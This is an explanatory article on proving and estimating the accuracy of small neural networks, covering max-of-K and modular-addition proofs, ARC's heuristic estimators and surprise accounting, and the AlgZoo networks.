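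The first two examples are weaker than they look, because they concern infinitely many digits or numbers. A network with a finite set of inputs always has a brute-force proof, so the obstacle is the length of the proof. Hash functions are a closer comparison, since a computer with enough time could check one on all inputs of a given length. In a similar example from Gross, random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular collection means comparing every pair. He says a substantially faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

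The claim that bounds on large networks will become useless is an extrapolation. ARC points to the max-of-K results, in which bounds loosen as proofs get shorter. Those results compare different proofs about the same small networks, so they don't measure what happens as networks get deeper. Longer inputs alone loosened the bounds only moderately, and the cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on sequences of 20 integers. Depth is the greater threat because worst-case bounds compound with every layer. Gross and colleagues also suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't compound.

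### Changing the network to suit the proof

Gross told AXRP that he had not yet found anything that seemed a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. Most of his remedies change the network so that the proof has less to rule out. For example, further training could push small values that do nothing useful towards zero. He was advising projects that tried this.

Setting noise from other useful circuits to zero would damage those circuits, so Gross suggests *derandomisation* instead. This replaces an arrangement that happens to work with a systematic one that is easy to check. For example, a network could place its vectors according to a known rule, and one short argument about the rule would then prove a limit on the overlap between every pair. With either remedy, the guarantee applies only to the modified network.

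Another option is to sample the remainder without changing the network. For a matrix product with n entries, Filan suggests computing about √n of them, chosen at random, and checking that they are small. Gross likes the idea but had not worked out how to combine such samples across several paths that share the same matrices. The guarantee would also be weaker, because a sample of 64 of the attention table's 4,096 entries would miss a single large entry more than 98% of the time. Sampling can therefore support a claim about most entries, but it can't replace the limit on the largest one.

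Gross's practical expectations are closer to ARC's than his theoretical optimism suggests. Unless developers train deployed models to be easier to interpret, he expects the only proofs about them to be ones that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical cases. He thinks proofs might be possible where the stakes are high enough for developers to accept the drawbacks of changing the model. He also expects the *mixture of experts* design to help somewhat, because it uses only a fraction of the model's weights on each input. In his example, a proof about a model with 600 to 700 billion weights might be about as long as one for a model with 40 billion.

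### Counting typical inputs

A proof can also rely less on worst-case assumptions about inputs. The forum post *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* points out that a network trained on random data may learn a method that works only on typical inputs. For example, if every input is a list of 100 fair coin tosses, the network can rely on there being between 35 and 65 heads, since fewer than 0.2% of lists fall outside that range. The proposed proof shows that the network is accurate on typical inputs and then puts an upper bound on the share of inputs that are atypical.

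Max-of-K has unusual inputs too. In the networks trained on four integers, attention increases so steeply with token size that three copies of 62 would not normally outweigh one 63. If a network behaved the same way on 20 integers, nineteen copies of 62 probably would outweigh one 63. Such an input is extremely rare, so a proof of average accuracy can tolerate an error on it.

To count these inputs, the method fixes the largest number M, the query token and one wrong answer k. Each position i then adds an amount pᵢf(xᵢ) to the lead of k over M. Here f(xᵢ) combines the attention that the token xᵢ attracts with how strongly it favours k, including a worst-case allowance for the effect of position on the output. The factor pᵢ is the effect of position on attention. The network can prefer k only if the sum of these amounts, S, is positive. A standard tool called the *Chernoff bound* limits how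 often this happens. For any positive number λ,

P(S > 0) ≤ E[e^(λS)] = E[e^(λp₁f(x₁))] × E[e^(λp₂f(x₂))] × …

The inequality holds because e^(λS) is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever S is positive. Because the tokens are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Fixing M makes the tokens slightly dependent, so the method treats each arrangement of the copies of M separately. For a given arrangement, each factor is an average over at most 64 tokens, and the number of factors grows linearly with sequence length, while the number of inputs grows exponentially. A computer searches for a good λ, and a poor choice loosens the bound but leaves it valid. Adding the bounds for all wrong answers gives a bound on the error rate for each M.

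For the coins, the same calculation with λ = 0.66 gives a factor of about 0.949 per toss. Multiplying the factors for all 100 tosses gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the chance of 66 or more heads. The true chance is about 0.09%, so the bound is loose but useful, and calculating it doesn't require listing 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

This is a proof because the independence of the tokens is part of the specification, whereas ARC's heuristic estimates presume independence between quantities inside the network. The post derives the method but reports no measured bounds, so their tightness is unknown. The method also starts from tables that are already multiplied out, so it does not address the rise from 1.85 to 97. It would be hard to apply to ordinary text, where words are far from independent and nobody can write down the exact distribution.

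### Group operations and modular addition

Later proofs cover networks with nonlinear layers, whereas the max-of-K network's only nonlinearity is its softmax. One set of networks learned to combine the elements of a *group*, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network must output the single reordering equivalent to doing one after the other, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

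In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that such networks represent group elements as matrices and use ReLUs to multiply them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same experiments and came to different conclusions. This disagreement makes the task a good test of whether a proof can support an interpretation that ordinary experiments leave open.

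Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned their interpretation into a proof. As Gross, a co-author, describes it, the proof starts with an idealised network. The symmetry of the group allows a short proof that this network is always right, and by what margin. The next step is to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal one. For example, if the ideal network scored the right answer at least 10 above every other, and each of the real network's scores was within 3 of the ideal network's, the right answer would still lead by at least 4.

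The calculation for the idealised network takes very little computation because that network has far fewer free parameters than the real one. Bounding the difference between the two takes about as much computation as running the real network several times. Gross says that essentially all of the proof deals with error terms, which fits ARC's diagnosis. But the techniques for handling those terms carried over unchanged from max-of-K, so researchers may not have to invent new ones for every network.

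Modular addition is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), earlier researchers had explained most of a network that performs it but had left the ReLU layer as a black box. Others had described that layer by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. Yip and colleagues found that the layer performs numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up boxes, one from each neuron.

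A simplified version of the network shows how an integral can add two numbers. The network places the inputs a and b on a circle at angles α and β. A neuron has its own angle φ and receives

cos(α − φ) + cos(β − φ) = 2 cos((α − β)/2) × cos((α + β)/2 − φ).

The neuron applies its ReLU and adds the result, multiplied by cos(γ − 2φ), to the score of each candidate answer, where γ is the candidate's angle. With very many neurons spread evenly around the circle, the total for each candidate is proportional to an integral over φ:

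∫ ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 − φ)) × cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(γ − (α + β)).

This is largest when γ = α + β, the position of the right answer. Because the circle looks the same from every starting point, the inputs and the candidate can be moved outside the integral. This leaves only a constant inside, here ⅔, and completing the proof only requires showing that it is positive. For this part of the network, the proof takes roughly as many operations as the number of weights plus the number of inputs, while brute force takes the number of weights multiplied by the number of inputs.

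The real network has a limited number of neurons, so its boxes are too tall in some places and too short in others. These errors mostly cancel, but Yip and colleagues do not know why they cancel as well as they do, so the proof must allow for the possibility that they add up. Gross calls the resulting bounds "kind of bad". This is the same problem of structureless error as before, but in a sum over neurons instead of a product of matrices.

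*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) proves a narrower property for a fuller transformer. It gives computer-aided proofs that a designed input overwhelms a model, meaning that adding any text up to a certain length doesn't change the output. The single-layer test model includes an attention head, ReLU neurons and layer normalisation, a rescaling step standard in language models. A worst-case result about attention losing information from long inputs helps bound the model's behaviour.

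### Proofs built from sparse features

The accuracy proofs for the max-of-K, group and modular-addition networks all cover models that learned exact mathematical tasks, not models trained on natural data. In the interview, Gross described an attempt to extend this work to language models with *crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to represent the activations from all of a model's layers as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at once.

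The proof would begin by assuming that the crosscoder describes the model perfectly, so that the model's final output could be computed from the features recorded for a piece of text, without running most of its layers. It would then measure how far the features are from the real input and bound how much this discrepancy can grow as it passes through the model. Gross proposes doing this for each feature and then bounding how strongly each pair of features interacts, because doing it separately for every text would save no work.

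With 10,000 features, there are so many pairs that the pairwise step would take roughly as much computation as running the model 100 million times, so it could save computation only on a dataset with more than 100 million inputs. In the interview, Gross and Filan tried to work out whether the method would take less computation than brute force, but did not settle the question.

About four weeks into the project, Gross expected its bounds to be "almost certainly" vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. He therefore planned to stop short of a full proof and use the size of the pairwise error terms to find where a crosscoder misses interactions between features.

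## Estimating where a proof would have to bound

A proof must allow for the worst case, but an estimate can assume that many small errors are unrelated, so that many of them cancel, though this assumption may be wrong. In the previous section's four-matrix example, if the signs are unrelated, each of the three multiplications increases the typical size of an entry by a factor of √2, which gives √8 ≈ 2.8. This is the true typical size, well below the proof's limit of 8, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. For four matrices that contain only 1s, the estimate would be too low by a factor of almost three.

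### Heuristic estimators

ARC's heuristic explanations rely on assumptions of this kind. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) makes the idea precise by defining a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes an exactly defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the quantity. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even when it has no arguments, whereas a program that checks proofs can return "don't know". Neither program searches for arguments, so an estimate is only as good as the arguments supplied. A heuristic explanation is an argument that the estimator uses to produce its estimate.

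The rule behind these arguments is the *presumption of independence*. If nobody has pointed out a relationship between two quantities X and Y, the estimator treats them as unrelated and uses

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. In Christiano and colleagues' examples, this presumption is the only uncertain step, and the rest is ordinary deduction.

### How new structure changes an estimate

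Nobody has found a pattern that would change the estimate that one in ten digits of π is a zero, but known patterns have already changed the estimate of how common twin primes are. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Up to a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs up to N. This count grows without limit as N increases, so the argument also predicts infinitely many pairs, which nobody has proved.

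The two events are related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is almost always odd too. This makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime as a random number, which doubles the estimate. Two thirds of all numbers are not multiples of 3, but when x is prime, this is true of x + 2 only about half the time, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to 1.5 times the original. The same correction for 5 reduces it to about 1.41 times the original, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to about 1.32.

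Some revisions are much larger. The same first step predicts about N/ln²N pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an estimate can be wrong. One is chance. The argument predicts about one twin-prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, which is mildly surprising but no reason to reject the argument. The other is that somebody may notice a relationship that changes the estimate completely. An argument open to such revision is *defeasible*. Its probabilities account only for chance, so the argument about neighbouring primes could give probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs and still be wrong.

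A valid proof never needs revising, and further proofs can only narrow the range of possible values, whereas a new heuristic argument can move an estimate up or down, even away from the truth.

The structure that makes an estimate wrong can also be hard to find. If cubes behaved like random numbers of the same density, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ should have about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in total. It has none, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a complicated formula, so without small solutions there can't be any large ones. The heuristic works better for a similar equation, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions that are very rare. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but one was found in 1988.

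### An estimator for a max-of-k network

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the presumption of independence to a transformer like the ones in the accuracy proofs. The transformer takes a sequence of ten distinct integers and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Wu estimated its *soft accuracy*, the average probability it gives to the right answer, using a single program as both the estimator and the argument.

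The program represents an uncertain quantity by ten numbers, the means of ten equally likely bins of its distribution. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, calculates the result for all 100 pairs of bin means, sorts the results, and groups them into ten new bins. Averaging within the new bins removes the extreme values. With two bins, for example, if X is 1 or 3 and Y is 0 or 10, then X + Y can be 1, 3, 11 or 13, but the new bins have means of 2 and 12.

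The program makes a separate estimate for each possible largest number v, starting with the attention scores. It multiplies the weights into tables, so the score at any position is the sum of an entry for the token and an entry for the position. For each possible last token, it calculates the distribution of the score for the largest number and for a randomly chosen other position.

These distributions involve a small approximation besides the binning, although Wu describes them as otherwise exact. The calculation treats the token at the other position as equally likely to be any number below v, but that position is sometimes the last one, whose token the program has already fixed.

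The first presumption of independence comes at the softmax, which turns scores into shares of attention. The share of the largest number is

X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉),

where X is the exponential of its score and the Ys are the exponentials of the other nine scores. The program treats all ten as independent and draws every Y from the same distribution. In a real input, only one of the nine smaller numbers can be v − 1, because no number repeats, but independent draws allow several. The program then averages over the possible last tokens.

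The program next handles the output scores, or *logits*, each of which is a sum of four terms: what the head copies from the largest number, what it copies from the other nine, the direct contribution of the last token, and a constant that depends on position. The program treats these terms as independent. In a real network, the shares of attention always add up to 100%, but under this assumption the largest number could receive 90% while the others receive 30% between them.

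In the term for the smaller numbers, the program also treats the attention a number receives as independent of what the head copies from it. But the number just below the maximum receives more attention than the other smaller numbers and also contributes most to a near-miss answer. Ignoring this connection understates the risk of near misses, which could help explain why Wu's estimates tend to be too high.

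A second softmax turns the 64 output scores into probabilities. The program again presumes that these scores are independent, although all 64 depend on the same ten integers. The estimate for v is the mean probability of the right answer. The overall estimate averages these over all v, weighted by how often each is the largest number. The calculation takes about three seconds. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, as in the cubic proof, but only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

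### How close the estimates are

For the trained network, the program estimated a soft accuracy of 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because a guess of exactly 1 would have been wrong by only 0.0001.

Wu's other test is more demanding. He added random noise to every weight in 100 copies of the network and measured each copy's soft accuracy on 10,000 random inputs. The estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling error is too small to explain this, since it is at most about half a point for one network and much less for the average of 100.

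Using more bins consistently lowered the estimate on the five noisy networks that Wu tried, so averaging within bins probably hides some of the bad cases, as it hid the extremes in the two-bin example. Wu did not measure how much of the overestimate comes from the bins and how much from the independence assumptions.

ARC describes Wu's network as the same model used in the accuracy proofs, and reports that his estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. The second claim is plausible, since the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 91.4% on average for sequences of ten. But neither study reports a bound and an estimate for the same network, inputs and measure. The main proofs were for sequences of four, and the cubic proof also covered inputs with repeated numbers, which make up more than half of all sequences of ten. The cubic proof measured how often the right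 answer had the highest score, so an input on which the network gives the right answer a 60% probability would count as fully correct in the proof but contribute only 0.6 to soft accuracy.

A proved bound of 91.4% can't be above the true accuracy, whereas Wu's estimates usually were. If a specification requires at least 95% accuracy and the program estimates 96%, an error of the average size would put the true figure at 93.5%, and the network would fail. Subtracting 2.5 points from every estimate would remove the average error for networks damaged by this kind of noise. Some of them would still be overestimated, and nobody knows what correction a differently trained network would need.

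### Misleading an estimator with true arguments

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that whoever chooses the arguments can steer the result, even if every argument is true. One example, from *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of the twenty digits, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, further from the true total of 78.

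Suppose an advocate wants a high estimate. Nine of the digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the advocate proves only those nine, the estimate is 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. An opponent who proves only the other eleven, which add up to 18, gets 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Both estimates are further from the truth than the original guess of 90.

The problem gets worse with more terms. A sum of 10,000 terms, each 1 or −1 with no pattern, is usually within about 200 of zero, but an advocate who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 5,000. A large network's output also depends on sums of very many small terms.

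In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues consider a debate between two opposing advocates and show that it can fail to help. Suppose that 100 terms equal 2 and 200 terms equal −1, for a total of zero, and that the advocates take turns revealing one term each. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100. The remaining 100 terms of −1 would bring it back to zero, but in an infinite sum the advocate for a high estimate never runs out of terms that raise it. The paper gives an infinite sum with a finite true value for which the debate pushes the estimate up without limit. Proving bounds on the quantity doesn't solve the problem either. In another example, the quantity must lie between −1 and 1, but advocates can swing the estimate between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

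A heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, with no information about how the advocate chose them, so it can't correct for that choice. Someone who knew that the advocate for a high total had revealed every digit of 5 or more would infer that the other eleven lie between 0 and 4, with an average of about 2. Their estimate would be 60 + 22 = 82, close to the true total of 78.

Christiano and colleagues accept this limitation and defend the estimates as reasonable beliefs only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They think the worst failures affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. They write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

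Wu is not worried about cherry-picking in his own case because his program has few free parameters and he did not use its results to decide how to modify it. This is relevant to judging his argument, but readers have to take it on trust. They can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. ARC's surprise accounting is an attempt to measure part of the cherry-picking problem by counting every free choice in an explanation as added surprise.

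### Conditions that a good estimator should meet

Even with arguments that nobody has cherry-picked, an estimator can draw bad conclusions. As a minimum, Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an estimator should meet six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If an argument proves that a quantity isn't negative, the estimate isn't negative either.
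- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- The estimator presumes independence when no argument points to a relationship.

Simple methods fail; for example, taking the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four must add up to 1, but the midpoint estimate for each is ½, which gives a total of 2. A more sophisticated method, *cumulant propagation*, meets every condition except respect for proofs, which it violates because it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

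The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The condition called *iterated estimation* is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digit example, the estimate is 90.5 after the proof that the first digit is 5. If the estimator then has to predict what its estimate will be after a proof of the second digit, the prediction must also be 90.5. That proof shows that the second digit is 4, so the estimate falls to 90, but the estimator could not have predicted this.

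A related condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that the error in one estimate be unrelated to any other estimate made from the same arguments or fewer:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π. If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it.

Neither condition prevents cherry-picking, and the paper does not claim that either does. The conditions concern what an estimator expects before it has processed an argument, but the advocate in the digit example chooses which proofs to present after looking at the digits.

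An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and handling them as a special case, without reasoning any better about anything else. Both conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because they involve the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a chosen distribution of problems. The simplest version of this condition, which they call *accuracy*, requires errors to average zero over the distribution. Wu's program fails this test on the noisy networks because its errors average about 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points would make it pass without improving its analysis of any network, and it might fail again on networks with a different kind of noise. Christiano and colleagues think this dependence on an arbitrary distribution may be the approach's greatest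 weakness.

Stronger versions require errors to be unrelated to particular simpler estimates, and these met difficulties on two test problems. One was to estimate the average product of many correlated, normally distributed variables with mean zero. The answer is a sum over all the ways of arranging the variables in pairs, and an argument can supply part of that sum. Finding the best weights for combining two partial sums requires knowing how much they overlap. The paper proves that calculating the overlap is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic problem. Sampling can approximate the overlap, but the paper's method may take exponentially long when the partial sums are nearly identical.

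The other problem was to estimate the *permanent* of a square table, the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Three simple estimates use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. The accurate way of combining them can give a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, such as a 3-by-3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate. It never gives a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, but it isn't accurate in the required sense.

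Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original conditions. They still expect a good estimator, if one exists, to satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had not found a satisfactory one. They also outline a different approach, in which a set of arguments acts as a statistical model of a network's activations. Wu's bins are a crude model of this kind.

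## Scoring an explanation in bits

*Surprise accounting*, a method from ARC, scores an explanation by adding two amounts of surprise, measured in bits: how surprising the fact still is given the explanation, and how surprising the explanation's own details are. A lower total means a better explanation. The method is meant to give cherry-picked arguments a bad score.

### Two kinds of surprise

An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) *bits* of surprise. A coin that lands heads has 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10. The total is

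total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of free parameters it has, or the number of times something in it "worked out" for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the fact would still be by chance, even with the explanation.

In the previous section's example, twenty digits add up to 78. If all twenty are random, a total of exactly 78 has a probability of about 2%, or 5.6 bits. If an advocate proves only the nine digits that are 5 or more, the other eleven must add up to just 18. Random digits do this about once in 8,000 tries, which is 13 bits. The selective argument makes the true total harder to account for, even before adding any bits for the selection. But this calculation requires the true total, which an estimator usually doesn't have.

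ARC compares the two parts of the score to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Length and tightness have different units, so it is unclear whether a proof of 95.3% accuracy in 2²⁵ operations is better than a proof of 70.2% in 2²¹. The two parts of the score can be added because both are measured in bits of surprise.

Statisticians use similar sums to choose between models of a dataset. The *Bayesian information criterion*, converted to bits, is

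(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The *minimum description length* principle chooses the model that needs the fewest bits to describe both the model and the data with its help. Both methods look for the best model, whereas surprise accounting takes a network as given and scores explanations of what it does. For a circuit that always outputs TRUE, the simplest model of the data is "always answer TRUE". This predicts every output but doesn't explain why that circuit produces it.

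### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

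The calculation assumes that each two-input gate was equally likely to be AND or OR, and that each wire was equally likely to have or lack a NOT gate. With no explanation, each output has a one-in-two chance of being TRUE, so the surprise is 256 × log₂ 2 = 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

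The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come directly from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. The pattern across these 15 pairs adds 15 bits to the explanation, bringing its total to 16.

This pattern means that partner gates in the first layer receive opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite too. If both are the same type, their outputs differ only half the time. The explanation does not yet cover the gate types, so the estimate averages over both cases, which halves the correlation at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the chance of TRUE is 0.78125. The remaining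 surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. One of the two halves is therefore TRUE for every input, which leaves no remaining surprise.

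| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, because it shows that the output is TRUE for every input. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR doesn't prove this, since an OR outputs FALSE when both its inputs are FALSE. Getting three in four requires assuming that the two halves are independent, and multiplying it over 256 inputs requires assuming that the outputs are independent too.

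The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves barely more than that, yet the final explanation depends on it. A search that kept only clear improvements could therefore discard the pattern and remain stuck at about 107 bits. This matters because ARC hopes to automate the search for explanations of trained networks. The search would start with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, then tune them to reduce total surprise while the network is training. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* already described finding sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

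### When to stop searching

ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

A cryptographic hash function shows why this is sensible. ARC expects no explanation of a hash function to do better than treating its output as random. Suppose someone presents an input whose hash begins with 20 zeros. A random output would begin that way about once in a million times, which is 20 bits of surprise. If the person found the input by trying about a million others, that search accounts for all 20 bits. If it was the first input they tried, the hash function probably has a weakness that nobody has pointed out. We can draw either conclusion without proving that the function behaves randomly.

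The same comparison applies to the circuit. Its designer chose the top half at random, copied and negated it to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. A random circuit would fit this pattern with probability 2⁻²³, which matches the 23 bits of the best explanation. ARC concludes that there is no further structure to exploit, unless the construction was accidentally redundant.

The explanation can be shortened slightly. Suppose a top gate receives x and y, its partner receives NOT x and NOT y, and an OR joins their outputs. The result is always TRUE if at least one of the two gates is an OR, and can be FALSE only if both are ANDs. Three of the four combinations work, so the explanation needs log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits for this pair instead of 1. A similar rule covers all seven pairs, except that two ORs become the combination that can fail if an odd number of NOT gates lies between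 the pair and the final gate. This weaker condition still proves that the output is always TRUE, and it reduces the total to 16 + 7 × 0.415 ≈ 18.9 bits. A match with the optimisation is therefore a reasonable signal to stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is the best one.

The score also shows when a lookup table can count as an explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. If the answers have no pattern, no explanation takes fewer bits in total, and ARC would accept the table as good enough. If the network has learned a simple rule that answers half the questions, an explanation that uses the rule would take little more than 500 bits, and the table would no longer be good enough. For the Boolean circuit, a table of all 256 outputs scores no better than no explanation.

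### What the score leaves undefined

Even the count of 1 bit for the final OR gate depends on a choice of alternatives. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs and one output, and if all of them had been equally likely, the count would be 4 bits. In a trained network the weights are real numbers, and there is no natural list of alternatives. The number of bits to count for noticing that a weight is close to 1 depends on how close it is and on which other values seemed possible.

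There is no settled definition of an explanation's surprise. It could be the explanation's length, the information it provides or the computation it takes, and these can give different totals. The surprise that remains after the explanation is also undefined if an estimator returns a single number without a probability distribution.

Wu did not do the accounting for his own estimator, but he strongly suspected that it would exceed its budget. He set the budget at the logarithm of the number of networks that training could have selected, which grows roughly with the number of weights. The budget should be smaller if the network's behaviour isn't sensitive to the weights' exact values. His network has 8,512 weights, and his program works with three 64-by-64 tables, with 12,288 entries in total. If each entry counted as a free parameter, the explanation would have more parameters than the network.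 The unexplained dimensions of Gross and colleagues' cubic proof raise the same difficulty, since they also outnumber the network's weights. But Wu's program calculates the entries from the weights, so it is unclear how many of them should count.

As one remedy, Wu suggested predicting the distribution of a result naively, then replacing that prediction with a more accurate one and adding the difference in bits to the total. He did not know whether this would bring the total within the allowed number of bits.

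The circuit example also starts from a fact established by checking every input, which is impossible for a large network. A researcher would have to start from samples instead, and might observe, for example, that bad outputs occur less than once in a million runs. The best explanation of that observation might show that bad outputs are much rarer than that, or impossible. In the circuit, if the researcher knew only that at least 99% of outputs were TRUE, the explanation from De Morgan's laws would still take far fewer bits than the alternatives, and it would show that the remaining outputs are TRUE as well.

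### AlgZoo: small networks that resist explanation

The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple algorithmic task. To explain why such a network does well, ARC looks for a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, one deduced from the network's weights rather than extrapolated from sampled outputs. For a network that chooses between ten positions, 10% would be a valid but very crude mechanistic estimate.

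For practical purposes, ARC compares the squared error of these estimates with that of running the network on random inputs, for a given amount of computation. It also uses surprise accounting to define *full understanding*, which requires a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are *recurrent*, meaning they read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons with the same weights at every step. If h is the list of hidden values and x is the next number, the new values are ReLU(Wh + wx). After the last number, another table of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position.

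| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a network by hand that finds its position perfectly, and its weights have the same signs as those of the trained network. After reading x₀ and x₁, one neuron holds max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the other holds max(0, x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For the sequence 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

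The trained network is slightly less regular. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where both coefficients are positive but change between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, their relative size guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, and perfect accuracy there would require equal coefficients. They differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong in two thin slivers next to the line. These slivers cover about 1 in 13,000 inputs (2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000), very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

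ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise for this explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the 10 weights and for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four safe regions;
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

Deriving the shape of the regions adds no bits, because it follows from facts already counted. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but nobody has measured the optimisation directly. The information in the weights gives a loose upper limit of 320 bits, if each weight takes up 32 bits.

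Checking regions one by one is practical here because there are only six. Their number grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so for much deeper networks the checks would take more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but it used the analysis to build an improved network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

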